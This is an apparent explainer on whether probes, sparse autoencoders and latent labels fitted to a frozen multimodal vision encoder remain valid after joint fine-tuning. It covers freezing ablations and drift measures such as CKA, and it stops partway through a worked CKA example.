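# Whether interpretability tools built on a frozen vision or audio encoder stay valid after the encoder is fine-tuned

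## What the tools are and what unfreezing changes

A multimodal language model answers questions about images or sound as well as text. Developers usually build one by connecting an existing network that turns images or audio into vectors (the encoder) to an existing language model (the decoder) through a small module of their own (the connector).

Researchers who want to know what a system with an image encoder and a decoder picks up from an image often study the encoder alone. It is smaller than the decoder, and many systems use the same few encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and SigLIP is a Google model of the same kind. Researchers fit their tools to the encoder's activations, which are the vectors its layers produce. Developers often then keep training the encoder together with the decoder, which changes the encoder's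 weights. Whether the tools still work afterwards has to be tested, and "work" can mean several things.

### One image through the model

Suppose a driving assistant receives a camera frame showing a red traffic light and the question "Can I go?" LLaVA, an open model common in interpretability work, has a simple design that illustrates how a model processes such an image. Its encoder, a version of CLIP, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and gives each patch a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the traffic light can also reflect the junction around it.

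The connector maps each patch vector into the space the decoder uses for words. The decoder receives the mapped patch vectors and the question's word vectors as one sequence and produces the answer word by word. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) describes the same design in Qwen2.5-VL, whose decoder treats patch vectors just like word vectors.

Newer designs are more complicated. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. Extra connectors take vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and add them to the decoder's first three layers. A tool fitted to the encoder's last layer therefore covers only part of what reaches the decoder. Audio systems share the general layout but use slices of time instead of patches.

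### Which weights move, and when

During training, the decoder predicts the words of a reference answer, and an algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, or loss. The algorithm works backwards from the decoder through the connector into the encoder. Freezing the encoder keeps its weights fixed regardless of these calculations.

The usual recipe, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes it, first trains the connector with the encoder and decoder frozen, then trains all parameters during instruction tuning, when the model learns to follow requests from worked examples. Qwen3-VL uses about 67 billion tokens to train the connector and then roughly 2.1 trillion with everything unfrozen. Other teams use different stages. *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (2026) adds one in between that trains the decoder while the encoder stays frozen. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical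 Report* (2025) describes a stage that trains the encoder and connector while the decoder stays frozen.

| Model and stage | Encoder | Connector | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, stage 0 | frozen | trained | frozen |
| Qwen3-VL, stages 1–3 | trained | trained | trained |
| AuroraEdge-V-2B, stage 1 | frozen | trained | frozen |
| AuroraEdge-V-2B, stage 2 | frozen | trained | trained |
| AuroraEdge-V-2B, stage 3 | trained | trained | trained |
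| SAIL-VL2's encoder, stage 1 | frozen | trained | frozen |
| SAIL-VL2's encoder, stage 2 | trained | trained | frozen |

An encoder is frozen only relative to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment. *Read Before You Use* (2026) fine-tuned the released Qwen3-VL with its encoder and connector frozen, training only small add-on matrices in the decoder. A tool fitted to the released encoder gives the same output before and after that fine-tuning, because the encoder's activations don't change. A tool fitted to SigLIP 2, the encoder the Qwen team started from, may not give the same output on Qwen3-VL's encoder, because the team trained SigLIP 2 further, first by itself and then jointly with the decoder.

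### Probes, dictionaries and labels

A linear probe is a weighted sum with a cut-off. Given an activation $h$, it computes

$$w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$ and $b$ is a constant, the bias. The probe reports "red light" when the result exceeds a threshold, usually zero. With more than two possible answers, each answer gets its own row of weights and its own bias, and the probe returns the answer with the highest score, $\arg\max(Wh + b)$. To fit a probe, researchers run labelled images through the encoder and adjust only the probe's weights and bias.

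A probe can score well without finding the intended property. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to read the attributes of one lettered node in a diagram. Early versions were almost perfect on some patches because they used shortcuts, such as the colour in the patch, without identifying the node. Adding diagrams that lacked the node fixed this. A red-light probe similarly needs examples that contain brake lights but no red traffic light.

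Someone has to choose a probe's property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate properties by itself, by learning to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. In the version that Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, train on CLIP, the two steps are

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e r), \qquad \tilde{r} = W_d s$$

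The input $r$ is an activation from the image encoder. Multiplying it by the read-in matrix $W_e$ gives one score per latent, and there are more latents than numbers in $r$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the write-out matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction $\tilde{r}$ is the sum of the surviving directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts both matrices to bring $\tilde{r}$ close to $r$. (SAE papers call these matrices "encoder" and "decoder", which have nothing to do with the image encoder and the language decoder.)

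Other SAEs replace TopK with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and add a penalty that keeps most scores at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of SAE, with a dictionary of 49,152 latents, on a frozen CLIP layer of 768 numbers.

The reconstruction is imperfect even on the encoder the dictionary was made for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a dictionary on CLIP's last layer explained 31.3% of the variance with one active latent per image, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. The average latent was also less specific to one concept with 50 active latents than with one. A reconstruction error on a changed encoder is therefore hard to interpret without the original encoder's error for comparison.

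Training gives each latent a number and a direction, but no name. Researchers usually label a latent by running a large image collection through the encoder and SAE, keeping the images that activate it most, and writing down what those images have in common. Lim and colleagues did this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and one of the latents they found fires on the printed word "MILK".

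Latents can instead be named by text matching. CLIP puts images and text in one space, so a script can compare a latent's direction with the vectors of many words and use the closest word as the name. Lim and colleagues credit Rao and colleagues (2024) with using CLIP's text encoder to name latents. These names depend on the image and text encoders being aligned, and training only the image encoder can break that alignment.

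Labels can be wrong even when the encoder is frozen. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a latent that responds to Brazil in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

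### Why the tools belong to one checkpoint

A probe stores a direction in the encoder's activation space. A dictionary stores thousands of directions, and a label is a claim about what activates one of them. Joint fine-tuning does not constrain these directions to stay the same, so the probe, dictionary and labels may no longer be valid afterward.

To see why, let $v$ be the encoder's output and suppose the connector begins by multiplying it by a matrix $A$. Now suppose that training rotates every encoder output, so that $v$ becomes $Rv$, and changes the connector's matrix to $AR^{-1}$. Then

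$$(AR^{-1})(Rv) = Av$$

The decoder receives the same input as before, so its answers and the loss don't change, but the probe now computes $w \cdot Rv$ instead of $w \cdot v$.

For example, suppose an image of a red light gives the activation $(0.9, 0.2)$, and the probe has weights $(1, 0)$ and bias $-0.5$. The score is $0.4$, which is above zero, so the probe detects a red light. If fine-tuning rotates the activation space by a quarter turn, the same image gives $(-0.2, 0.9)$. The old probe's score falls to $-0.7$, and it does not detect the light. A refitted probe with weights $(0, 1)$ and the same bias scores $0.4$ again.

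This only shows what the loss permits. Real training starts from the pretrained weights and may barely move them, and drift measures such as CKA estimate how much an encoder has changed. The problem is awkward because the tools fail silently. An old probe still returns a score for any vector of the right length, and a Top-k SAE still selects $k$ latents per activation, with their old labels, however badly the dictionary fits.

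The misfit shows up as higher reconstruction error. When Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP as an image classifier, with no language decoder involved, the original dictionary's FVU (its error as a fraction of the activations' variance) rose from 0.22 to 1.28, so the error was larger than the variance itself.

### Four meanings of "still valid"

Suppose the driving assistant's developers trained a dictionary on the frozen encoder, found a latent that fires on red traffic lights and labelled it "red traffic light". They also set up an alert that logs every frame where this latent is active and the assistant advises driving on. Then they train the encoder and decoder jointly on a large set of dashcam questions, and someone asks whether the latent is still valid.

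They may be asking whether the information is still present, meaning that the encoder's activations still separate frames with a red light from frames without one. A refitted probe tests this, and the answer can depend on where in the model the probe sits. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, fitted new probes to encoders before and after vision-language training. In two models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, probes on the encoder's output became less accurate at identifying objects, but probes further downstream recovered much of the lost accuracy. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery happened at the connector. In a third model, PaliGemma, the encoder had hardly changed.

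When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no single direction captures. Fitting a more flexible probe can help check for this. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a probe with a curved boundary scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear one, so the linear probe had missed little in that case.

The alert works only if the old latent, with its old matrices and threshold, still fires at red lights. The encoder can keep the information without this happening, as in the quarter turn above, where the information is intact but the old tool misses it. If the old latent still sorts the frames correctly, though, the information must be there. Testing whether it does requires running labeled frames through the new encoder and the old dictionary.

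The label can be wrong even when the latent does well on that test. After joint training, the latent might still fire on nearly every red light but also on brake lights and red shop signs. A test set of red lights and empty roads would miss the change. The label "red traffic light" is meant to cover everything that activates the latent, so checking it requires collecting the top-activating images again, from a pool varied enough to include things likely to be confused with red lights.

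The last question is whether the decoder uses the information. The assistant might tell the driver to stop because the cars ahead are standing still, without using the traffic light at all. Yoshida and colleagues found, for example, that probes could recover an arrow's direction from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL 8B, yet the model's answers about direction were right 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

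Settling this requires an intervention. In the same study, researchers took late-encoder patch vectors from which a probe could tell a node's shape and replaced them with an average vector. Accuracy on questions about shape fell 55.7 percentage points further than when they replaced the same number of random patches, so the answers did depend on those vectors. A dictionary lets the intervention target a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features* increased the activation of a "pencil" latent in LLaVA's encoder while the model wrote a love poem about a blank white image, and at high settings the poem was about pencils. A null result would be harder to interpret in a model like Qwen3-VL, because the decoder also receives vectors from earlier layers, which a change at the last layer does not affect.

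Freezing the encoder fixes its activations, so a probe or latent returns the same value for a given image. The decoder can still learn to use different parts of those activations, as it can in any training stage that updates only the decoder.

Which meaning matters depends on what the developers want to do. To decide whether new tools are worth fitting, they only need to establish presence. The alert works only if the old latent fires at red lights and little else. Supporting a claim in an accident review that the assistant disregarded the light requires evidence from intervening on the decoder's input, because an active latent in the log doesn't show this.

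## Choosing whether to freeze the vision encoder

Suppose the driving assistant's developers have a red-light probe and a labelled dictionary for the pretrained encoder, and are about to train the full system. If they freeze the encoder, both tools keep giving the same readings and training takes less compute. If they update it, the assistant may answer better, but they will have to test both tools again.

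There are settings in between. At each training step, the algorithm changes the encoder's weights by roughly

$$\Delta\theta = -\,m\,\eta\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), $\eta$ is the learning rate for the rest of the model and $m$ is a multiplier for the encoder. Setting $m$ to 0 freezes the encoder, and setting it to 1 trains it like everything else. Developers can also pick a value such as 0.1, or start near zero and raise it gradually. Freezing only some layers and penalising drift are further options, which a later section covers.

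One reason to update the encoder is that encoders like CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images to captions, which they can often do without keeping track of where things are. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) argues that such encoders typically lack spatial and relational understanding, and that harder tasks such as captioning can teach it. Without that understanding, the driving assistant could detect a red light but fail to identify which lane it controls.

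Updating the encoder can also damage it. Early in training, the connector is still poor, so the gradients that reach the encoder contain little useful information about how to change it. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which multimodal training degraded a pretrained encoder.

Freezing also saves compute, because a frozen encoder needs only the forward pass, not the backward pass that calculates the gradients. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, estimate that running a frozen encoder takes a third of the compute needed to train it.

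### How practice changed

The early systems Flamingo (2022), BLIP-2 (2023) and the first LLaVA (2023) all froze the encoder. LLaVA's training updated the connector alone, then the connector and decoder together, and never changed CLIP. A dictionary fitted to the original CLIP can therefore be used without modification on LLaVA's encoder.

Google trained every part of PaliGemma during multimodal pretraining, rather than following the common practice of freezing the vision encoder. The 2024 model joins the SigLIP encoder to a two-billion-parameter decoder. To protect SigLIP from bad gradients early in training, Google raised the encoder's learning rate slowly from zero.

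Developers now commonly update the vision encoder during training. Qwen3-VL's developers train it in every stage after the first. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model whose encoder was left unfrozen throughout training so that it could acquire Korean-centric abilities. Some developers still freeze the encoder, and Brown and colleagues list Meta's Muse Glimmer (2026) among the models with a frozen one.

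Two newer designs don't use a pretrained encoder. According to Brown and colleagues, Kimi K3 (2026) trains its encoder from random weights together with the decoder. Other models, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, have no separate encoder and feed pixel patches almost directly into the decoder. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, does have a vision encoder, with 292 million parameters.

| Model | Vision encoder in multimodal training | Earlier encoder on which to build tools |
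|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | pretrained, frozen | exists and stays the same |
| PaliGemma (2024) | pretrained, updated | exists but changes |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | pretrained, updated after stage 0 | exists but changes |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | pretrained, frozen | exists and stays the same |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | trained from scratch with the decoder | none |
| Inkling (2026) | no separate encoder | none |

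You can't always tell from a model's family name whether it has an encoder. Brown and colleagues cite Gemma 4 as a model without one. But *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) takes its vision encoder from the Gemma 4 family and lists Gemma 4 among the models that keep their encoders frozen. The family evidently includes both designs, so anyone planning to reuse a tool should find out which one their checkpoint uses.

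### What the comparisons found

The best evidence on freezing comes from ablations, in which researchers train the same system twice and change one choice. Five studies have compared frozen and updated encoders this way, with conflicting results.

Beyer and colleagues compared freezing the vision encoder with updating it during PaliGemma's multimodal pretraining, using a shortened run of 100 million examples. They then fine-tuned each model separately on a range of tasks. After fine-tuning, freezing the encoder had made no difference to the average score. Before fine-tuning, however, the model with the updated encoder had clearly lower perplexity on pretraining tasks that need spatial understanding, meaning it gave the correct answers higher probability.

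PaliGemma's default transfer recipe trains every weight, including the encoder's, so an encoder that stayed frozen through pretraining could still adapt to each task afterwards. The transfer result is therefore better evidence about when to update the encoder than about whether to update it, and it doesn't show that a permanently frozen encoder does just as well.

In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether to freeze the encoder during instruction tuning, using 23 encoders. They paired each encoder with the same seven-billion-parameter decoder, trained the connector on 1.2 million examples and then tuned on 737,000 instructions. Unfreezing the encoder improved scores on general questions, text and chart reading, and vision-centric questions such as counting and depth. Scores on knowledge questions barely changed. The team could not unfreeze some of the larger encoders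 because of the extra compute required.

The knowledge result probably reflects the benchmarks, whose questions the decoder can mostly answer without the images. When Tong and colleagues removed the images, scores on the four knowledge benchmarks fell by less than five points. A better encoder can't add much to such tests, so an average that includes them will understate how much updating the encoder improves vision.

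*Rethinking the Mixture of Vision Encoders Paradigm for Enhanced Visual Understanding* (Nasr Azadani, Riddell and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Its model, LEO, combines two encoders, InternViT, which already had vision-language training, and SAM, which learned to outline objects. LEO averaged 67.5 over eight benchmarks with both encoders frozen during instruction tuning, and 65.6 with both updated. SAM on its own also scored higher when frozen, at 53.7 against 51.4.

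Brown and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They pretrained their own CLIP-style encoder, called MetaCLIP, and then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder from scratch with the encoder either frozen or updated. Both versions used the same total compute, including the encoder's pretraining. A frozen encoder needs less compute, so that version could train on more data, but it averaged 45.5 over 16 benchmarks against 47.5 for the updated one. The updated version led by 3.7 points on text and charts, 2.9 on general questions, 1.4 on vision-centric questions and 0.3 on knowledge. The frozen version did slightly better on text-only benchmarks, at 55.1 against 54.7.

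Much of the score doesn't depend on the image. In a smaller run by the same team, a model that saw only blank images still scored 28. Measured from that baseline, the updated encoder's two-point advantage is about a tenth of what vision contributes. The main limitation is that the decoder started from random weights, whereas most developers start from a trained language model.

The largest gain comes from EmbeddingGemma 2, which turns text, images, video or audio into a single vector for search and similar tasks instead of writing answers. Schechter Vera and colleagues compared a frozen and a trainable vision encoder while the model was learning to reproduce a larger model's vectors. On a benchmark of images, video and documents, the trainable version scored 52.27 and the frozen one 48.18. Both scores come from an intermediate recipe, not the released model, and they don't measure the effect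 of training an encoder jointly with a language decoder that generates text.

| Comparison | Training stage | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr Azadani and colleagues, average of 8 benchmarks | instruction tuning | 67.5 | 65.6 |
| Brown and colleagues, average of 16 benchmarks | all multimodal training | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Brown and colleagues, text and charts | all multimodal training | 36.6 | 40.3 |
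| Brown and colleagues, knowledge | all multimodal training | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Schechter Vera and colleagues, overall | learning from a larger model's vectors | 48.18 | 52.27 |
| Schechter Vera and colleagues, images | learning from a larger model's vectors | 44.35 | 50.10 |
| Schechter Vera and colleagues, documents | learning from a larger model's vectors | 60.59 | 62.26 |

The studies use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row. The studies also differ in which questions improved most when the encoder was updated. Questions about text and charts improved most in Brown and colleagues' study, while questions about documents improved least in Schechter Vera and colleagues' study. A developer therefore can't assume that updating the encoder mainly helps with reading.

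### Why the results differ

No study varies all the likely causes, so any explanation is partly inference. The amount of training data is one candidate, since an encoder trained on few examples may lose general abilities before it gains new ones. Tong and colleagues found some evidence that more data helps. They unfroze DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and raised the number of instructions from about 0.7 million to 5 million. On several benchmarks, the resulting model beat a CLIP-based model trained with the smaller set.

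Data volume doesn't explain why updating the encoders hurt LEO, however. Nasr Azadani and colleagues tuned it on about a million examples, more than the 737,000 with which Tong and colleagues saw gains. Having several encoders doesn't explain it either. Nasr Azadani and colleagues note that Eagle, which also has several, got competitive results only after its encoders were unfrozen.

The LEO paper attributes the drop in performance to how LEO cuts each image into high-resolution tiles before encoding it. The encoders already receive fine detail, so further training has less to add and can erase what they learned earlier. This is a hypothesis, and a learning rate too high for the encoders could produce the same drop.

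Learning rate matters a lot in at least one setting. Brown and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch with a one-billion-parameter decoder and varied the learning-rate multiplier $m$. The model averaged 36.3 with $m = 1$, 32.8 with $m = 0.1$ and 31.2 with $m = 0.01$, while a model with no encoder scored 31.0. An ablation at the lowest rate would have made the encoder look useless, when it had hardly trained.

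A pretrained encoder is less sensitive to the learning rate, because it already works before joint training begins. When Brown and colleagues updated MetaCLIP at a tenth of the usual rate, the average benchmark score was 43.1, against 43.2 at the full rate. At the lower rate, scores on text and chart questions fell from 36.6 to 32.9, while scores on vision-centric questions rose from 46.0 to 48.4. A low rate is attractive to anyone who wants to keep old tools working, since smaller steps should change the encoder less. That still has to be measured, because these benchmark scores don't show how much the encoder changed.

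The choice also depends on how much the encoder's new task differs from its old one. HyperCLOVA's developers wanted Korean-centric abilities that the encoder lacked. The encoder in EmbeddingGemma 2 came from a model that generates text and had to work in one that compares vectors. Both encoders had something specific to learn. An encoder that has already had long joint training on similar images has less to gain, so freezing it in a further round of fine-tuning is likely to sacrifice less performance.

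A stronger encoder before joint training does not guarantee a stronger system after it. As Brown and colleagues gave MetaCLIP more pretraining, the accuracy of a linear probe for ImageNet categories rose from 80.4% to 84.4%. After identical joint training that updated the encoder, the system with the shortest-pretrained encoder scored 43.2 on visual questions, while the one with the longest-pretrained encoder scored 41.6. Probe accuracy on object categories in the original encoder is therefore a poor guide to which encoder to choose, let alone to how it will behave after training.

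The driving assistant's developers should run a small version of these ablations on their own dashcam questions, because published averages aren't enough to decide whether to freeze its encoder. They should try more than one encoder learning rate, split the results by type of question, and include a run with blank images to see which questions need vision. If the updated encoder gains two points on reading road signs and nothing on traffic lights, the developers can weigh that against the work of checking the tools again.

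### What freezing preserves for interpretability

If the encoder stays frozen, each latent's activation on a given image does not change. The images in a collection that activate a latent most therefore stay the same, and so does the basis for its label. The developers can also attribute any change in the assistant's answers to the connector and decoder, because the encoder did not change.

Freezing the encoder also lets researchers use one tool on several models. EmbeddingGemma 2's audio encoder is identical to the one in two Gemma 4 models, so a tool built on that encoder would work in all three. If many systems share one frozen encoder, researchers can justify putting more effort into its tools than they could for a single product.

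This guarantee holds only if the encoder stays frozen in every stage, including any later fine-tuning by a customer. A developer who freezes it during pretraining but then follows PaliGemma's default transfer recipe will change the encoder.

The input format also has to stay the same. Brown and colleagues trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, then raised the size to 448 by 448 for instruction tuning, which increased the number of patches from 256 to 1,024. They had to stretch the encoder's table of patch positions to fit the larger grid. After such a change, a frozen encoder produces different activations for the same photograph, even without further training. A probe fitted at the lower resolution needs testing at the higher one, and the same applies to a switch from whole images to tiles.

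In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) froze both the vision transformer and the language model and trained only a linear adapter to connect them. They froze the language model so that they could use SAEs other researchers had already trained on it.

Freezing the decoder rules out one explanation for what those SAEs show. If an SAE reconstructs the decoder's activations badly at image positions in an ordinary multimodal model, the cause could be that fine-tuning changed the decoder, or that image vectors are unlike the text on which the SAE was trained. With the decoder frozen, only the second explanation remains. If a latent labelled "red" on text also fires on a picture of a red light, the adapter must have mapped the image into a direction that the language model already used.

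However, developers don't freeze both the encoder and decoder in most current models. In Qwen3-VL and other models with full joint training, the decoder can adapt to images and may learn ways of handling them that wouldn't appear in a frozen decoder. Training only the connector also weakens the model. In PaliGemma's ablations, pretraining only a linear connector led to an average transfer score of 70.7, compared with 77.2 when all parts were trained, and the later transfer step didn't close the gap. Results from a fully frozen system are good evidence about what a linear map can carry from one pretrained network to another, but weaker evidence about a deployed model whose encoder and decoder have changed together.

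Developers who only need their encoder tools to stay valid can freeze just the encoder and train the decoder, as LLaVA's developers did. The red-light probe will still give the same outputs for the same images, and the decoder can learn to use the encoder's output. However, tools fitted to the decoder need checking after training.

A team that updates the encoder can keep a copy of the original. The alert for red lights could run the old probe on that copy alongside the assistant, which would require a second forward pass per frame. The alert would reliably log what the original encoder detects, but not what the assistant's updated encoder passes to the decoder.

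### Encoders trained from scratch, and models without one

All of this assumes that the encoder was trained before joint training began. Kimi K3's encoder starts from random weights and is trained jointly with the decoder, so there is no frozen original to fit a probe on and there are no earlier labels to preserve.

Training the vision encoder from scratch, jointly with the decoder, may become more common because it can perform as well as starting from a pretrained encoder. In the comparison where the updated MetaCLIP encoder averaged 47.5, a from-scratch encoder of the same size averaged 49.0, and the best of four pretrained encoders, which had learned from images alone, averaged 49.3. With a four-billion-parameter decoder, the from-scratch encoder averaged 51.2 and the best pretrained one that Brown and colleagues tried averaged 48.1. At each decoder size, the models had equal total compute,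 including pretraining, so the from-scratch models could have more joint training.

Beyer and colleagues found the reverse in 2024. When they reset any part of PaliGemma to random weights before multimodal pretraining, performance fell dramatically. The two results are compatible because SigLIP had already processed 40 billion image-text pairs, while a reset encoder had only 100 million examples to relearn from in the shortened PaliGemma run. A team with a small training budget and a free pretrained encoder is much closer to that situation than to that of a large laboratory training everything itself.

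Researchers can still fit probes and dictionaries to an encoder trained from scratch once training has finished. However, public dictionaries for CLIP or SigLIP won't fit it, and researchers can't name its latents by comparing them with CLIP's text vectors, because it never learned to match a text encoder. They can also fit tools to a checkpoint saved during training, but those tools may no longer be valid when training ends.

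If a model has no encoder, researchers must first decide where to put the probe. In Brown and colleagues' model, a single linear layer turns each image patch into a vector for the decoder. That vector holds little more than the patch's pixels in another form, so a probe for traffic lights would have to read the decoder's layers. The team compared activations between layers and found that the image vectors kept changing through blocks 4 to 13 of 28. A researcher looking for something like an encoder's output would probably start near the end of that range.

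What a probe finds at an image position in the decoder also depends on whether that position can attend to the text. In the models that Brown and colleagues trained, the image comes first and its positions can't attend to the text that follows, so a red-light probe there gives the same reading whatever the question is. In PaliGemma's decoder, image positions can also attend to the question, so a red-light probe there could give different scores for one photograph, depending on whether the question is about traffic lights or the weather.

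Current evidence suggests that models perform worse on visual questions without an encoder. At 1.7 billion parameters, the encoder-free model averaged 39.0, compared with 44.4 for the model with an encoder trained from scratch. Most of the gap came from questions about text and charts, where the scores were 25.2 and 38.2. Enlarging the decoder by the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters didn't help when total compute stayed the same. Across five decoder sizes, the encoder-free design needed about three times the compute to match the design with an encoder.

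However, a slightly deeper input network that compressed 640-by-640 images into the same number of vectors did match the encoder's average score. Brown and colleagues also matched it by moving the vision-only weights into the decoder's first eight layers, where they work alongside the weights that text uses. Given these results, more models might drop the separate encoder, even if they keep weights reserved for vision.

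An encoder-free model also has no separate vision encoder to freeze. In LLaVA, a developer can train the decoder on new text without changing the vision encoder's weights, but an encoder-free model processes text and images with the same weights. If the driving assistant were encoder-free, fine-tuning it only on written traffic law could change how it represents a red light and make the probe unreliable.

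## Measuring how far the encoder has moved

Suppose the driving assistant's developers fine-tune the encoder. They then have the original checkpoint, on which they built the red-light probe and the dictionary, and the new one inside the assistant. Before testing each tool, they can measure representation drift, which is how much the two checkpoints' activations differ on the same images. They don't need labels for this, and they can reuse the same saved activations for every tool at the same layer.

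Drift measurements show which layers and kinds of image changed most. They are weaker evidence about whether a particular tool still works, because a common measure can show no change when a probe has failed and a large change when the probe still works.

### Collecting the activations

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of images covering the conditions in which the tools have to work, such as daylight, night and rain, and record the condition of each image.
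2. Run every image through both checkpoints with the same resolution, cropping and tiling, and with random steps such as dropout switched off.
3. Save the activations at the layer where the tool sits, and at a few layers before and after it.
4. Store them as two matrices, $X$ for the original encoder and $Y$ for the updated one, so that the same row always comes from the same image or patch.
5. Calculate each measure separately for every layer and every condition.

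The assistant's answers shouldn't influence which images go into the set. One way to ensure this is to rank a benchmark's examples by a hash of their IDs and keep the first 100 with distinct questions, as *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) describes.

A row can hold one patch's vector or the average over a whole image. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) averages over all image positions to measure drift in robot-control models. Averaging keeps the matrices small, but it can hide local changes. If a traffic light covers 4 of LLaVA's 576 patches and only those patches change, the average moves by less than 1% of the change in each patch. Checking a probe that reads single patches therefore requires a patch-level comparison.

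Two controls make the results easier to interpret. Running the original checkpoint twice should give identical activations, and if it doesn't, something in the image processing differs. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ shows what score a measure gives when the images no longer match. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model and 0.02 with shuffled rows, so the 0.79 reflected real similarity between the layers.

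### CKA, embedding distance and effective rank

Linear CKA starts by subtracting the average row from each matrix, which centres the activations on zero. For centred $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent way to calculate it is to build a table of how similar each image is to every other image on the original encoder ($XX^\top$), build the same table for the updated encoder ($YY^\top$), and take the cosine between the two tables. CKA is high when images that resembled each other before training still do.

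Rotating all the activations doesn't change CKA, because the similarities between them stay the same. Multiplying every activation by the same number or adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change it either. Any of these changes can make a probe misclassify inputs, because its direction and cut-off are fixed.

CKA can also be high because there are too few images. If $X$ and $Y$ contain unrelated random noise, with $N$ rows and $d$ equally variable columns, CKA is about $d/(N+d)$. For activations of 1,024 numbers, that is 0.91 with 100 images and 0.09 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the problem, and the shuffled control measures how much of it remains.

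The bootstrap, the usual way to put an error bar on a measurement, draws images at random with replacement, so some images appear more than once. *Inverse-LLaVA* warns that these repeats can inflate CKA when activations have many dimensions. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids this.

Embedding distance compares each activation with its own later version, as does cosine similarity:

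$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert y_i - x_i\rVert, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

Both $D$ and $C$ change when the activations rotate. The size of $D$ depends on the scale of the activations, so it is easier to interpret as a fraction of their average length. $C$ doesn't depend on length, so if training halves every activation, $C$ stays at 1, but a probe that needs a score above 0.5 may stop detecting red lights.

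Both are averages, so they can hide a change in a rare kind of image. If only 2% of the frames contain a red light, a large shift in those frames barely affects $D$. Looking at the frames that moved furthest, as well as the average, helps catch such shifts.

Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, define it as

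$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $X$. For centred activations, $p_i$ is the share of the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the variance lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1. If it is spread evenly over ten, the effective rank is 10. A 90/10 split between two directions gives 1.38. Some other definitions don't square the singular values, which gives higher numbers, so ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

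Effective rank describes one checkpoint at a time. Two checkpoints can have the same rank and use completely different directions.

### Why high CKA does not certify a tool

Suppose an encoder's activations each consist of two numbers, the first reflecting whether there is a red light and the second whether the road is wet. The old probe has weights $(1, 0)$ and bias 0, so it predicts a red light when the first number is positive. Training then rotates all activations by 90 degrees, which turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$.

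| Frame | Original activation | Rotated activation | Old probe's score before | Old probe's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light, dry road | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| red light, wet road | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| no red light, dry road | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| no red light, wet road | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |

Before the rotation, the probe gets all four frames right. Afterwards it reports a red light whenever the road is dry, and gets two of the four right, which is no better than guessing. The activations are already centred, so CKA follows directly from the formula:

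$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}0&16\\-4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16^2 + 4^2}{\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+16^2}} = \frac{272}{272} = 1$$

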